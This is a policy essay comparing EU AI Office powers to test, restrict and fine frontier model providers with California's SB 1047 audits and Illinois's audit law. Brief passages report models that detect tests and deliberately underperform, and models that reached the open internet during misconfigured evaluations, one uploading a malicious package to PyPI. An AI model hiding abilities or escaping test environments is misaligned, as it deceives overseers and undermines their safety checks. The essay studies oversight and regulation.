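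SB 1047 would have barred Board members from having a financial interest in any entity the Board regulated, when appointed or during their term. The EU panel's rules rely more on disclosure. California's stricter rule is safer, but it would have made the industry seat hard to fill, because a salary or shares from a frontier developer would presumably have counted as a financial interest. The seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller AI company, or to a former employee of a large one who had sold their shares.

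The bill protected political independence much less than the EU rules do. It barred Board members from taking instructions from anyone, yet they would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The Governor's five appointees would have formed a majority, and the Governor could have dismissed any of them over a vote. In the EU, the Commission can dismiss a panel member who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality, but it has no general right to dismiss one for being difficult. It could decline to reappoint the member after two years, but that is a milder threat to someone who can return to a university post.

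Both bodies were designed for part-time work. SB 1047 let Board members hold other jobs compatible with their duties, and nine part-timers could probably manage one set of regulations a year. Part-time service is a bigger problem for the scientific panel, because developers release models throughout the year and a warning is most useful in the weeks before a launch. National authorities can also take up panel members' time by asking for their help through the AI Office.

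The pay rules make this worse, because the Commission pays panel members only when they act as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks the AI Office has requested. Otherwise it covers only their travel and, in some cases, subsistence. Members who investigate a model on their own initiative, draft an alert and persuade 30 colleagues to support it would apparently do so unpaid.

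## Testing models and auditing developers

Documents and outside experts can give an enforcer reason to worry about a model, but finding out what it can do usually requires testing it. The AI Act lets the AI Office run its own tests. SB 1047 would have relied on private auditors to check each year whether a developer was obeying the law and following its own safety protocol. The results of those audits would not have established whether the developer's model was dangerous.

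### The AI Office's power to evaluate a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model:

- to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The systemic-risk ground covers only models with systemic risk, but it is quicker than the compliance ground because the Office doesn't have to request documents first. The words "in particular" mean that the Office doesn't have to wait for an alert either. If the Office suspected that a model could help someone attack a power grid, it would probably use this ground. The compliance ground suits slower disputes, such as one with a provider that keeps giving vague answers about its security.

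On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, but it doesn't need the Board's agreement and could presumably ask for the members' views in writing. Before requesting access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

Articles 2 to 4 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 set out the detailed rules on access. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did. When the European Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components it wants to examine, the conditions and a deadline. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the request must also state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and the fines for refusing. The provider can ask for more time, but the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

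The decision can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These standards matter because a serious test may involve running a model thousands of times, and a provider could drag it out for weeks by offering a slow connection. Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation specifies who pays for the computing power.

The regulation lists several kinds of access that the Commission may demand:

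- an application programming interface (API), through which testers send the model requests and receive its answers, much as a paying customer would;
- internal access;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

The list isn't exhaustive, and access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have. This matters because models offered to customers normally have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests. A tester who sees only refusals learns that the safeguards worked on those requests, but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. So developers often test versions without the safeguards, and employee-level access should let the Office do the same.

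Providers must also remove technical or other constraints that would "materially impede" the evaluation. Without this rule, an automatic misuse filter might lock the Office out of its account after a single test request for help attacking a power grid.

The Commission's most unusual power is to require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the Office's questions might train its next model to answer them safely without making it safer in general, which would make the test useless, possibly without the Office noticing.

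### Industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, submitted one of the most detailed responses.

CCIA Europe called the proposed access "unlimited" and disproportionate. It wanted the Commission to use an API by default and demand deeper access only as a last resort, because source code and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It argued that giving the Commission the same access as a developer's employees would go far beyond comparable EU laws and set a "dangerous precedent".

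The Commission largely kept its position on access. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it keeps employee-level access and doesn't make the API the default. I think this was the right decision, because an API is enough for testing how a finished product responds to its users but is poorly suited to finding out what a determined attacker could get from the model.

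The objection to switching off logs was stronger. Logs help a provider notice intruders, including one who has stolen the Commission's credentials, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models. According to CCIA Europe, the draft would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging. The association wanted the Commission to drop this power and suggested running tests in a controlled environment that kept the logs confidential. The final version mentions only disabling logging, and only as far as necessary. A provider that offered a controlled environment of this kind could now argue that switching off the logs was unnecessary.

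Industry also won some safeguards on outside experts. CCIA Europe had complained that providers couldn't formally object to an expert. Providers can now submit reasoned observations about an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the Act's criteria. Experts must also commit to maintaining security protocols throughout their appointment. But the Commission didn't bar an expert from evaluating competing providers, or require experts to delete what they receive.

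CCIA Europe also opposed direct appointments from the scientific panel, arguing that the Act doesn't give the panel the task of evaluating models. This argument was weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. The association's concern about conflicts of interest was stronger. A member who had voted for an alert about a model might be reluctant to conclude, after testing the model, that the alert was mistaken.

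The remaining changes were procedural. The minimum time for answering preliminary findings rose from 14 days in the draft to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks. The companies gained some protection in how the Commission conducts a case, but they can withhold very little from its evaluators.

### Outside experts and evaluation contracts

The Commission can appoint outside experts in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest, build a standing list from the applications, and later choose from that list without a further procedure. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the work under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. If a launch were only weeks away, only the panel or an existing list would be practical.

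The Commission has to weigh shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months when it judges an expert's independence. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban would have excluded many of the best candidates, since people usually learn to test unreleased models by working with the companies that make them.

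The AI Office has already bought substantial outside help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a €9.08 million tender in six lots, five of which each cover one area of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The contractors are to hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model might cause harm and what level of capability should be concerning, then build evaluations on that basis. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice specifies that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, which should make it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

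The CBRN contract went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years and includes adversarial testing of frontier models and regular briefings for the Commission. The other members are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, with three specialist subcontractors. The contract partly fills a gap in the AI Safety unit, whose expertise is strongest in cybersecurity. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, announced that it had won the work on sociotechnical risks.

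These contracts are useful but not large. If all six lots run for three years, as the CBRN one does, the Office will spend an average of about €500,000 a year on each. The British government awarded a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for buying outside evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025). That is about twice the monthly rate of the EU tender, and the institute also had dozens of technical staff writing its own tests.

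The Code of Practice also provides for external evaluators, whom providers themselves bring in to help demonstrate compliance. The European Commission has acknowledged that the credibility of these evaluations depends on who carries them out, and it has been consulting experts on how independent and qualified evaluators must be. Until it settles these requirements, providers have considerable freedom to decide who counts as an external evaluator.

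### Models the EU has tested so far

The AI Office had announced no Article 92 evaluation by early December and gone no further with OpenAI and Anthropic than requesting information, as Stanciuc reported.

However, another EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, was testing two frontier models in September, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed that month, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA negotiated its access. The AI Act's power to evaluate models belongs to the AI Office and comes from Article 92. The Next Web wrongly presents ENISA's testing as one of the first practical examples of that power, which it attributes to Article 55, a provision that sets out providers' duties.

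ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Anthropic agreed in principle in June to let ENISA use Mythos but did not provide access until September, three months after selected partners received Mythos 5, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

Part of the delay was outside Anthropic's control. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide, even for its own staff abroad. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

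A repeat of that order would be a serious problem for the AI Office. The Commission could demand access under Article 92 and threaten a fine, but an American company would be unlikely to break US export rules to avoid one. If the model was never offered in Europe, the Commission might have little reason to insist. But if European customers were already using it, the Office could be responsible for supervising a model that its staff couldn't lawfully access.

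ENISA's access is also too limited for a formal evaluation. Anthropic allows the agency to use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes and has not given it the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web reports that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA is testing, although different safeguards can produce very different results. Defensive use should teach ENISA a lot about flaws in European software, but judging whether the model is too dangerous to release requires testing how well it can carry out cyberattacks.

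### What a competent test needs

The UK AI Security Institute shows what a government can do with a capable testing team. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that the institute found Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time. Such tasks usually have an outcome that a computer can check, such as finding hidden text on a protected machine, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

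A score like this is good evidence that a model has dangerous skills, but it doesn't establish that the model could black out a city. An attacker has to combine many such steps inside an unfamiliar network, often while defenders try to stop them. To test for that, the AI Office would need a realistic copy of a grid operator's network and people who understand both industrial control systems and AI agents. It would also need to give the model good tools and enough attempts. Testers who are less skilled than a real attacker at getting the best out of the model will underestimate the danger.

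The tests must be secure. In September, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. A new team in Brussels could make the same mistake as these experienced developers. The Commission and ENISA are working on a European plan for access to advanced models that includes a secure testing platform, built with the Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. The Office therefore had its legal power to test dangerous models several months before the EU expected this platform to be ready.

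Testing is also difficult because frontier models often suspect that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or fail a task on purpose to hide an ability. Realistic tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Commission's right to inspect and change the state of a system could help, because researchers can sometimes find signs of this suspicion in a model's internal activity and suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes. However, most of the few people who can do this well work for the developers.

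### California's annual audit

Under the final text of SB 1047, auditors would have checked whether a developer complied with the section containing its main safety duties, including the duty to carry out its safety and security protocol as written.

The bill made some of these duties fairly easy to audit. A protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. If a developer had promised to test every model for its ability to attack industrial control systems, an auditor could have asked for the results.

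Other duties in the same section called for more judgment. Developers had to take reasonable care and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On a strict reading, an audit of compliance with the section had to cover this ban too, so a conscientious auditor would have had to consider how dangerous the model was. But the bill did not require the auditor to run any tests. It granted access to unredacted "materials" as necessary for the audit, without mentioning the model itself. The auditor could have used the developer's test records to plan how to repeat its experiments, but might have needed the developer's permission to run them.

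The audit report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
- any violations the auditor had identified, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The assessment of internal controls might have been the most valuable part of the audit. After a violation, a company can usually produce a document showing that someone was responsible for preventing it. An auditor who interviewed staff could have found out whether that person was ever able to delay a launch.

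Developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, so auditors who wanted repeat business would have had a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem and manages it with professional standards, liability and rules on independence. SB 1047 left most of this to GovOps, whose rules had to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits and be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until GovOps issued those rules, due by 2027, little would have stopped a developer from hiring a lenient firm that knew little about AI.

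The penalties for dishonest auditors were small and badly drafted. The bill banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but the penalty clause mistakenly cited the paragraph about publishing the report and giving it to the Attorney General. The mistake probably wouldn't have mattered, because the clause also penalised auditors who intentionally or recklessly violated the other audit provisions, and a person who knowingly misrepresents something does so intentionally.

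The bill's penalty amounts contain a second mistake. The $50,000 maximum for a first violation refers only to the section on computing clusters, so the bill sets no clear maximum for an auditor's first violation. A court would probably have applied the same limit to auditors, with $100,000 for each later violation and $10 million in total for related ones. An auditor might well have earned more than $50,000 in fees for auditing a model that cost more than $100 million to train. The risk of losing its reputation would have deterred an auditor more than the fine, at least if it had other clients.

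### Whether anyone could have done the audits

One objection to starting audits in 2026 is that hardly anyone was qualified to audit a frontier developer. The best later evidence on this comes from METR, an independent evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

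This is a modest amount of work, roughly 28 person-weeks. Repeating it at eight developers every year would take about five people. But METR examined only one question, whereas an SB 1047 audit would also have covered cybersecurity, shutdown procedures, the whole safety protocol and the safeguards on each covered model. Even if that took five times as long, 25 skilled people could have audited all eight companies. The obstacle was finding even that many people who were both qualified and independent.

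The assessment also shows how uncertain the answer can be even with very good access. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR's estimate from its main benchmark fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. An auditor could have honestly reported a range this wide, but the Attorney General would have struggled to win a lawsuit with it.

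METR has also been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, however, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing.

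The most relevant example for SB 1047 is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. A good auditor would look for this sort of problem, where a model appears safe enough but the company may have crossed a limit it set for itself.

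This evidence counts against the claim that nobody could have done the work, but it doesn't show that there were enough auditors for every developer, or that METR could have handled an uncooperative developer. Anthropic invited METR in, and a company that wanted to hide something could have steered its reviewers towards more flattering evidence. People qualified for this work are also in demand elsewhere. FAR.AI and its partners are now busy with the AI Office's contracts, and the UK institute and the developers recruit from the same small community.

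Accounting and security firms could have done part of the auditing. They know how to check whether a company has followed its written procedures, and they could have hired specialists to judge the tests, as FAR.AI's consortium does with experts on chemical and nuclear threats. Audits in 2026 would probably have been competent on security and record-keeping but uneven on the science.

Secrecy was another problem. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but outsiders couldn't check the reasoning.

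Under SB 1047, Anthropic's reason would probably have justified the same redactions in a published audit report, because the law would have allowed redactions to protect trade secrets. But the Attorney General could have asked to see the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

### Later laws

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, four years later than SB 1047 would have. The legislature then removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 instead requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model.

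Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As under SB 1047, the auditor will examine the developer's compliance and internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

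The Illinois law settles several matters that SB 1047 would have left to GovOps. Auditors need demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. They can't have any financial interest in the developer except their fee, which can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, according to Wilson Sonsini.

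These are sensible improvements, but the developer will still choose and pay its auditor. The start date also gives Illinois's auditors about a year and a half to prepare after the law's passage in July 2026, only a few months longer than the 15 months between SB 1047's veto and the date its first audits would have begun. The larger advantage is that auditors can now copy the work of reviewers such as METR, which was much less possible in 2024.

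| | AI Office evaluation | SB 1047 audit (from the bill's text) | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | When the Office has grounds, since August 2026 | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2028 |
| Who does it | The Office or experts the Commission appoints | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor the developer hires |
| What they examine | Compliance or systemic risks | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance and internal controls |
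| Access | Up to employee level, including weights | Unredacted materials | Necessary materials, including unredacted versions |

### Finding dangerous capabilities and broken promises

The EU's design is much better suited to finding dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer honestly runs the grid-attack test in its protocol, but the test is too easy to reveal what the model can do. A Californian auditor could have confirmed that the developer followed its protocol, and might have had no reason to look further. The AI Office could build a harder test and run it on a version of the model without safeguards.

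However, the Office can't examine every model in this depth, so it has to choose which ones to examine. It also has to know what to look for. If nobody suspects that a model has learned to manipulate industrial equipment, the evaluators may spend their time on biology instead. The risk modelling contracts should help, but the CBRN work won't finish until early 2029.

California's design would have been better at catching developers that broke their commitments. It required annual audits, whether or not anyone suspected a problem, and auditors would have seen internal records that the developer had no duty to send to the state. If a developer had skipped the grid-attack test because it was behind schedule, a competent auditor should have noticed. The AI Office could discover the skipped test by requesting the results, or by evaluating the provider's compliance if its answers were inadequate.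 But the Office isn't required to check each provider regularly, and with so few enforcement staff it will have to be selective.

SB 1047 would have required an audit every year rather than before each release, so the audit would often have come too late to protect the public. A developer that skipped a test in February might not have faced an auditor's questions until December. The prospect of an audit could still have made the developer less willing to skip the test.

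Some of developers' important decisions would be hard to find under either design. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers decide for themselves what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when they have tested enough. Access to a model doesn't reveal these decisions, and providers don't have to disclose them as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the frontier labs, which would give officials something like the access METR had at Anthropic without needing a company's invitation.

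Auditing a company against its own protocol also encourages vague promises, since a developer that commits to little has little to violate. SB 1047 partly guarded against this by requiring objective, detailed protocols and by making their quality relevant in court, including how they compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer whose protocol was noticeably weaker than its competitors' could therefore have passed its audit but struggled to convince a judge that it had taken reasonable care.

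## Stopping a release and punishing violations

Suppose the AI Office's tests confirm that the model in the earlier example could help someone attack a power grid, and the developer still plans to release it next week. The European Commission could tell the company to hold the model back. Judges would be involved only if the company challenged the decision. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge first.

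### What the Commission can request

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure from a provider, where "necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

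The compliance measure is of little use against safety failures because it doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider of a systemic-risk model hadn't tested it properly, the Commission could fine the company or restrict the model until the tests were done, but it couldn't use the compliance measure to make the company run them.

The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. Restriction, withdrawal and recall have no such precondition, so under the Act's wording the Commission could remove a model from the market more easily than it could ask for a better misuse filter. A court would probably not allow that, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to defend a withdrawal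 if it had never tested the model or tried anything milder.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions extend easily to models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also tries to take back or disable what customers already have. For a model that runs on the provider's servers, either one means cutting off European access. Neither would retrieve copies of published weights.

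Providers must comply with a European Commission request under Article 93 of the AI Act, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. But the Act gives the Commission no way to switch off a model directly, so if a provider refuses, the Commission depends on the fine.

Most cases will probably end before that point. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission requests anything. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. Such commitments would spare a small office long legal proceedings. For example, a developer could commit to delaying a launch until it had fixed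 a safeguard.

If a company breaks its commitments, the Commission could reopen the closed proceedings, as its implementing regulation expressly allows. To fine the company, the Commission would then have to establish one of the grounds listed in Article 101, which don't include breaking a commitment.

### Urgent orders

Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, without first evaluating the model or holding a dialogue. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

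A company that hasn't released its model may not have infringed anything yet, since it is disputed whether most of the Act's duties apply before release. A missed notification would be the safest ground for an order, because the duty to notify clearly begins before release. But a court might question whether a missed notification justifies an order meant to address a threat to the power grid.

The company's existing products might provide a better ground. Article 5(3) allows orders against a provider and doesn't expressly require the order and the infringement to concern the same model. If the company had assessed cyber risks badly for the models it already sells in the EU, and the same people had assessed its next model in the same way, the Commission could make the untested argument that the next model's release should wait.

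Whether the Commission can evaluate models before release also depends on how early the Act's duties apply, though *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports this power without qualification. If the duties begin with training, as the Commission believes, poor risk management at that stage is already an infringement, and the Commission can use Article 5(3) to stop a launch. If the Commission is wrong, it may have to wait until launch to act. An order issued a few hours after launch would still prevent most of the harm from a model on the provider's servers, but it would come too late if the weights had been published.

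The Commission's right to give itself this power is also doubtful. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but can't add to it. This one cites as its legal basis Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which concerns the arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6), which concerns the procedure for cases that may lead to a fine. An urgent ban on a product doesn't fit comfortably under either.

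CCIA Europe argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that the Commission should delete the draft's clause on interim measures, because the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation provide for such measures only against AI systems, not models. Failing that, it asked for a right to be heard and a requirement for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission made none of these changes, and the power in the final text matches the draft wording reported in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

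The complaint about hearings is fairly weak. Recital 164 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation. Those include a hearing before a measure is taken, or as soon as possible afterwards if the matter is too urgent to wait.

The complaint about the legal basis is more serious. EU legislators explicitly gave the Commission interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act, but they did nothing similar for general-purpose models. The Commission's best argument is the 1980 case *Camera Care*, in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any effect. Article 93 lets the Commission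 restrict a model, so a court could apply the same reasoning here.

Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, strongly supported the Commission's power to order interim measures, because failures in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to the companies that build on it and to their users. But Uuk criticised the Commission for allowing these measures only before it opens proceedings, and called the limit arbitrary. The Commission kept the limit, so if it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it may be unable to order interim measures for the conduct in question just as the case becomes more serious.

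The Commission can avoid much of this trouble by using Article 93 instead. The implementing regulation confirms that it may do so before opening proceedings, and Article 93 doesn't require an infringement for a restriction. The penalty for ignoring an Article 93 measure is also clearer, because Article 101 doesn't mention interim orders. A company that ignored an interim order could argue that the Commission may fine it only for the original infringement. A cautious Commission lawyer would probably cite both Article 93 and the power to issue interim orders.

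Neither kind of order applies outside the EU market. An American developer could comply with one and launch in the United States on the same day, and someone there could use the model to attack a European power grid.

The developer would still lose European customers because of the order, and some companies might prefer to fix the model for everyone. But technology companies are used to launching later in Europe. Meta released its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until that December.

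CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could affect many products built on a model, so waiting until the model is in wide use creates its own risk. If a hospital's software depends on the model, an order that protects the public from one danger might expose patients to another. The Commission therefore has good reason to act before release if it can.

### Fines

A fine takes several steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings against the provider.
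2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings and, if asked, gives access to the file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents without redactions, under strict terms of confidentiality.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence.
4. The Commission decides whether the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and sets the fine.

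The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover.

A fine requires at least negligence, so a provider that tested its model carefully but still missed a danger should not be fined. The Commission could still restrict the model, because Article 93 doesn't depend on fault. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and what the company promised under the Code of Practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

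The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, including a request for information, restarts this period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. A small office can therefore deal with the most urgent cases first without losing the chance to impose fines in the others.

A fine is less suited to making a company stop. A provider that expected to earn more from a model than the maximum fine might keep selling it. Regulators usually address this with periodic penalty payments, which grow until the company complies. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 mentions such payments but doesn't provide grounds, a procedure or a maximum for them, while the EU's two main laws on online platforms do. The final implementing regulation doesn't provide them either, so the Commission would have a weak legal basis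 for charging a provider by the day.

### The talk of recalls

In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalls, one of the Commission's strongest powers. He said the same day that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", according to Cornelißen, who notes that the Commission had not previously spoken of recalls in connection with particular incidents. The Austrian outlet Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) treated the remarks as a threat of bans. Five days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

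A recall would have done little about the incidents that prompted the question. The model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach was one OpenAI used only internally, and a company can't recall a model it never supplied. The remarks make more sense as a warning about future products. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and advises project managers to plan for losing access to a model in the EU.

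### What the Attorney General could have asked a court for

SB 1047 gave neither the Attorney General nor any other official the power to order a developer to do anything. The Attorney General could only have sued. Under the California Legislature's final text, a court could have granted:

- an injunction, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it;
- a declaration that the developer had broken the law;
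- damages, including punitive damages for the worst conduct;
- civil penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for any later one;
- legal costs, and any other relief the court considered appropriate.

The simplest way to stop the release in the power-grid example would have been the bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the Attorney General would have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable. The Attorney General would have had no state body to test the model, and the developer's experts would probably have argued the other side.

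A case about procedure would often have been easier to win. If the developer had promised in its safety and security protocol to test whether the model could attack industrial control systems, and didn't, it would have violated the bill. The judge could have ordered the developer to run the test before release without deciding how dangerous the model was.

California law also makes it easier for public bodies to get preliminary injunctions, which apply until a full trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the state's Supreme Court held that when a local law expressly provides for injunctions and the public body enforcing it will probably win the case, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. SB 1047 expressly provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General could have relied on this presumption. A developer could have tried to rebut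 the presumption by showing that a delay would cause the company grave harm, and a developer in a close race with its competitors would certainly have tried.

Developers might also have argued that a ban on publishing a model's weights was unconstitutional censorship, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech. This defence would have been weaker for a model that customers could use only through the developer's servers, because the state would then have been regulating a service.

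A major advantage of an injunction over an EU order is that a court could have barred a San Francisco developer from releasing a model anywhere. An injunction binds the company rather than protecting a particular market, and SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases was not limited to releases in California. The developer would probably have argued that California can't regulate business in other states, but it would have had to obey the injunction while it appealed, unless a court suspended it.

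### The August 2024 amendments

In August 2024, SB 1047's author accepted amendments that changed when California could act. The final text limits the large penalties, but not the Attorney General's lawsuits in general, to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent threat. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the limit as applying to the lawsuits themselves, which is a common misreading.

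The amendments nearly swapped the conditions for penalties and injunctions. Under the July text of SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought the 10 and 30 per cent penalties for any violation from 2026 on, but a court could have issued an injunction only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

| | July 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties of 10 and 30 per cent | For any violation | Only for violations that cause harm or pose an imminent threat |
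| Injunctions | Only if the model has caused harm or poses an imminent threat | No such limit in the bill |
| Shutdown or deletion of a model | Named as possible orders | Not named |
| What the developer must provide | Reasonable assurance of safety | Reasonable care |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, described the new rule on injunctions as a simplification. Calvin wrote that California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would be "high but reachable when truly necessary". If so, the change made less practical difference than the two texts suggest. The change still helped the Attorney General with procedural violations, since a skipped test might not have counted as an imminent threat.

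The bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, but a court could probably still have ordered either under its power to grant any appropriate relief. The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care mattered more. It required a developer only to act as a sensible company would, so the Attorney General would have had to show carelessness to win many cases. A separate ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk applied, as written, even to a developer that had been careful.

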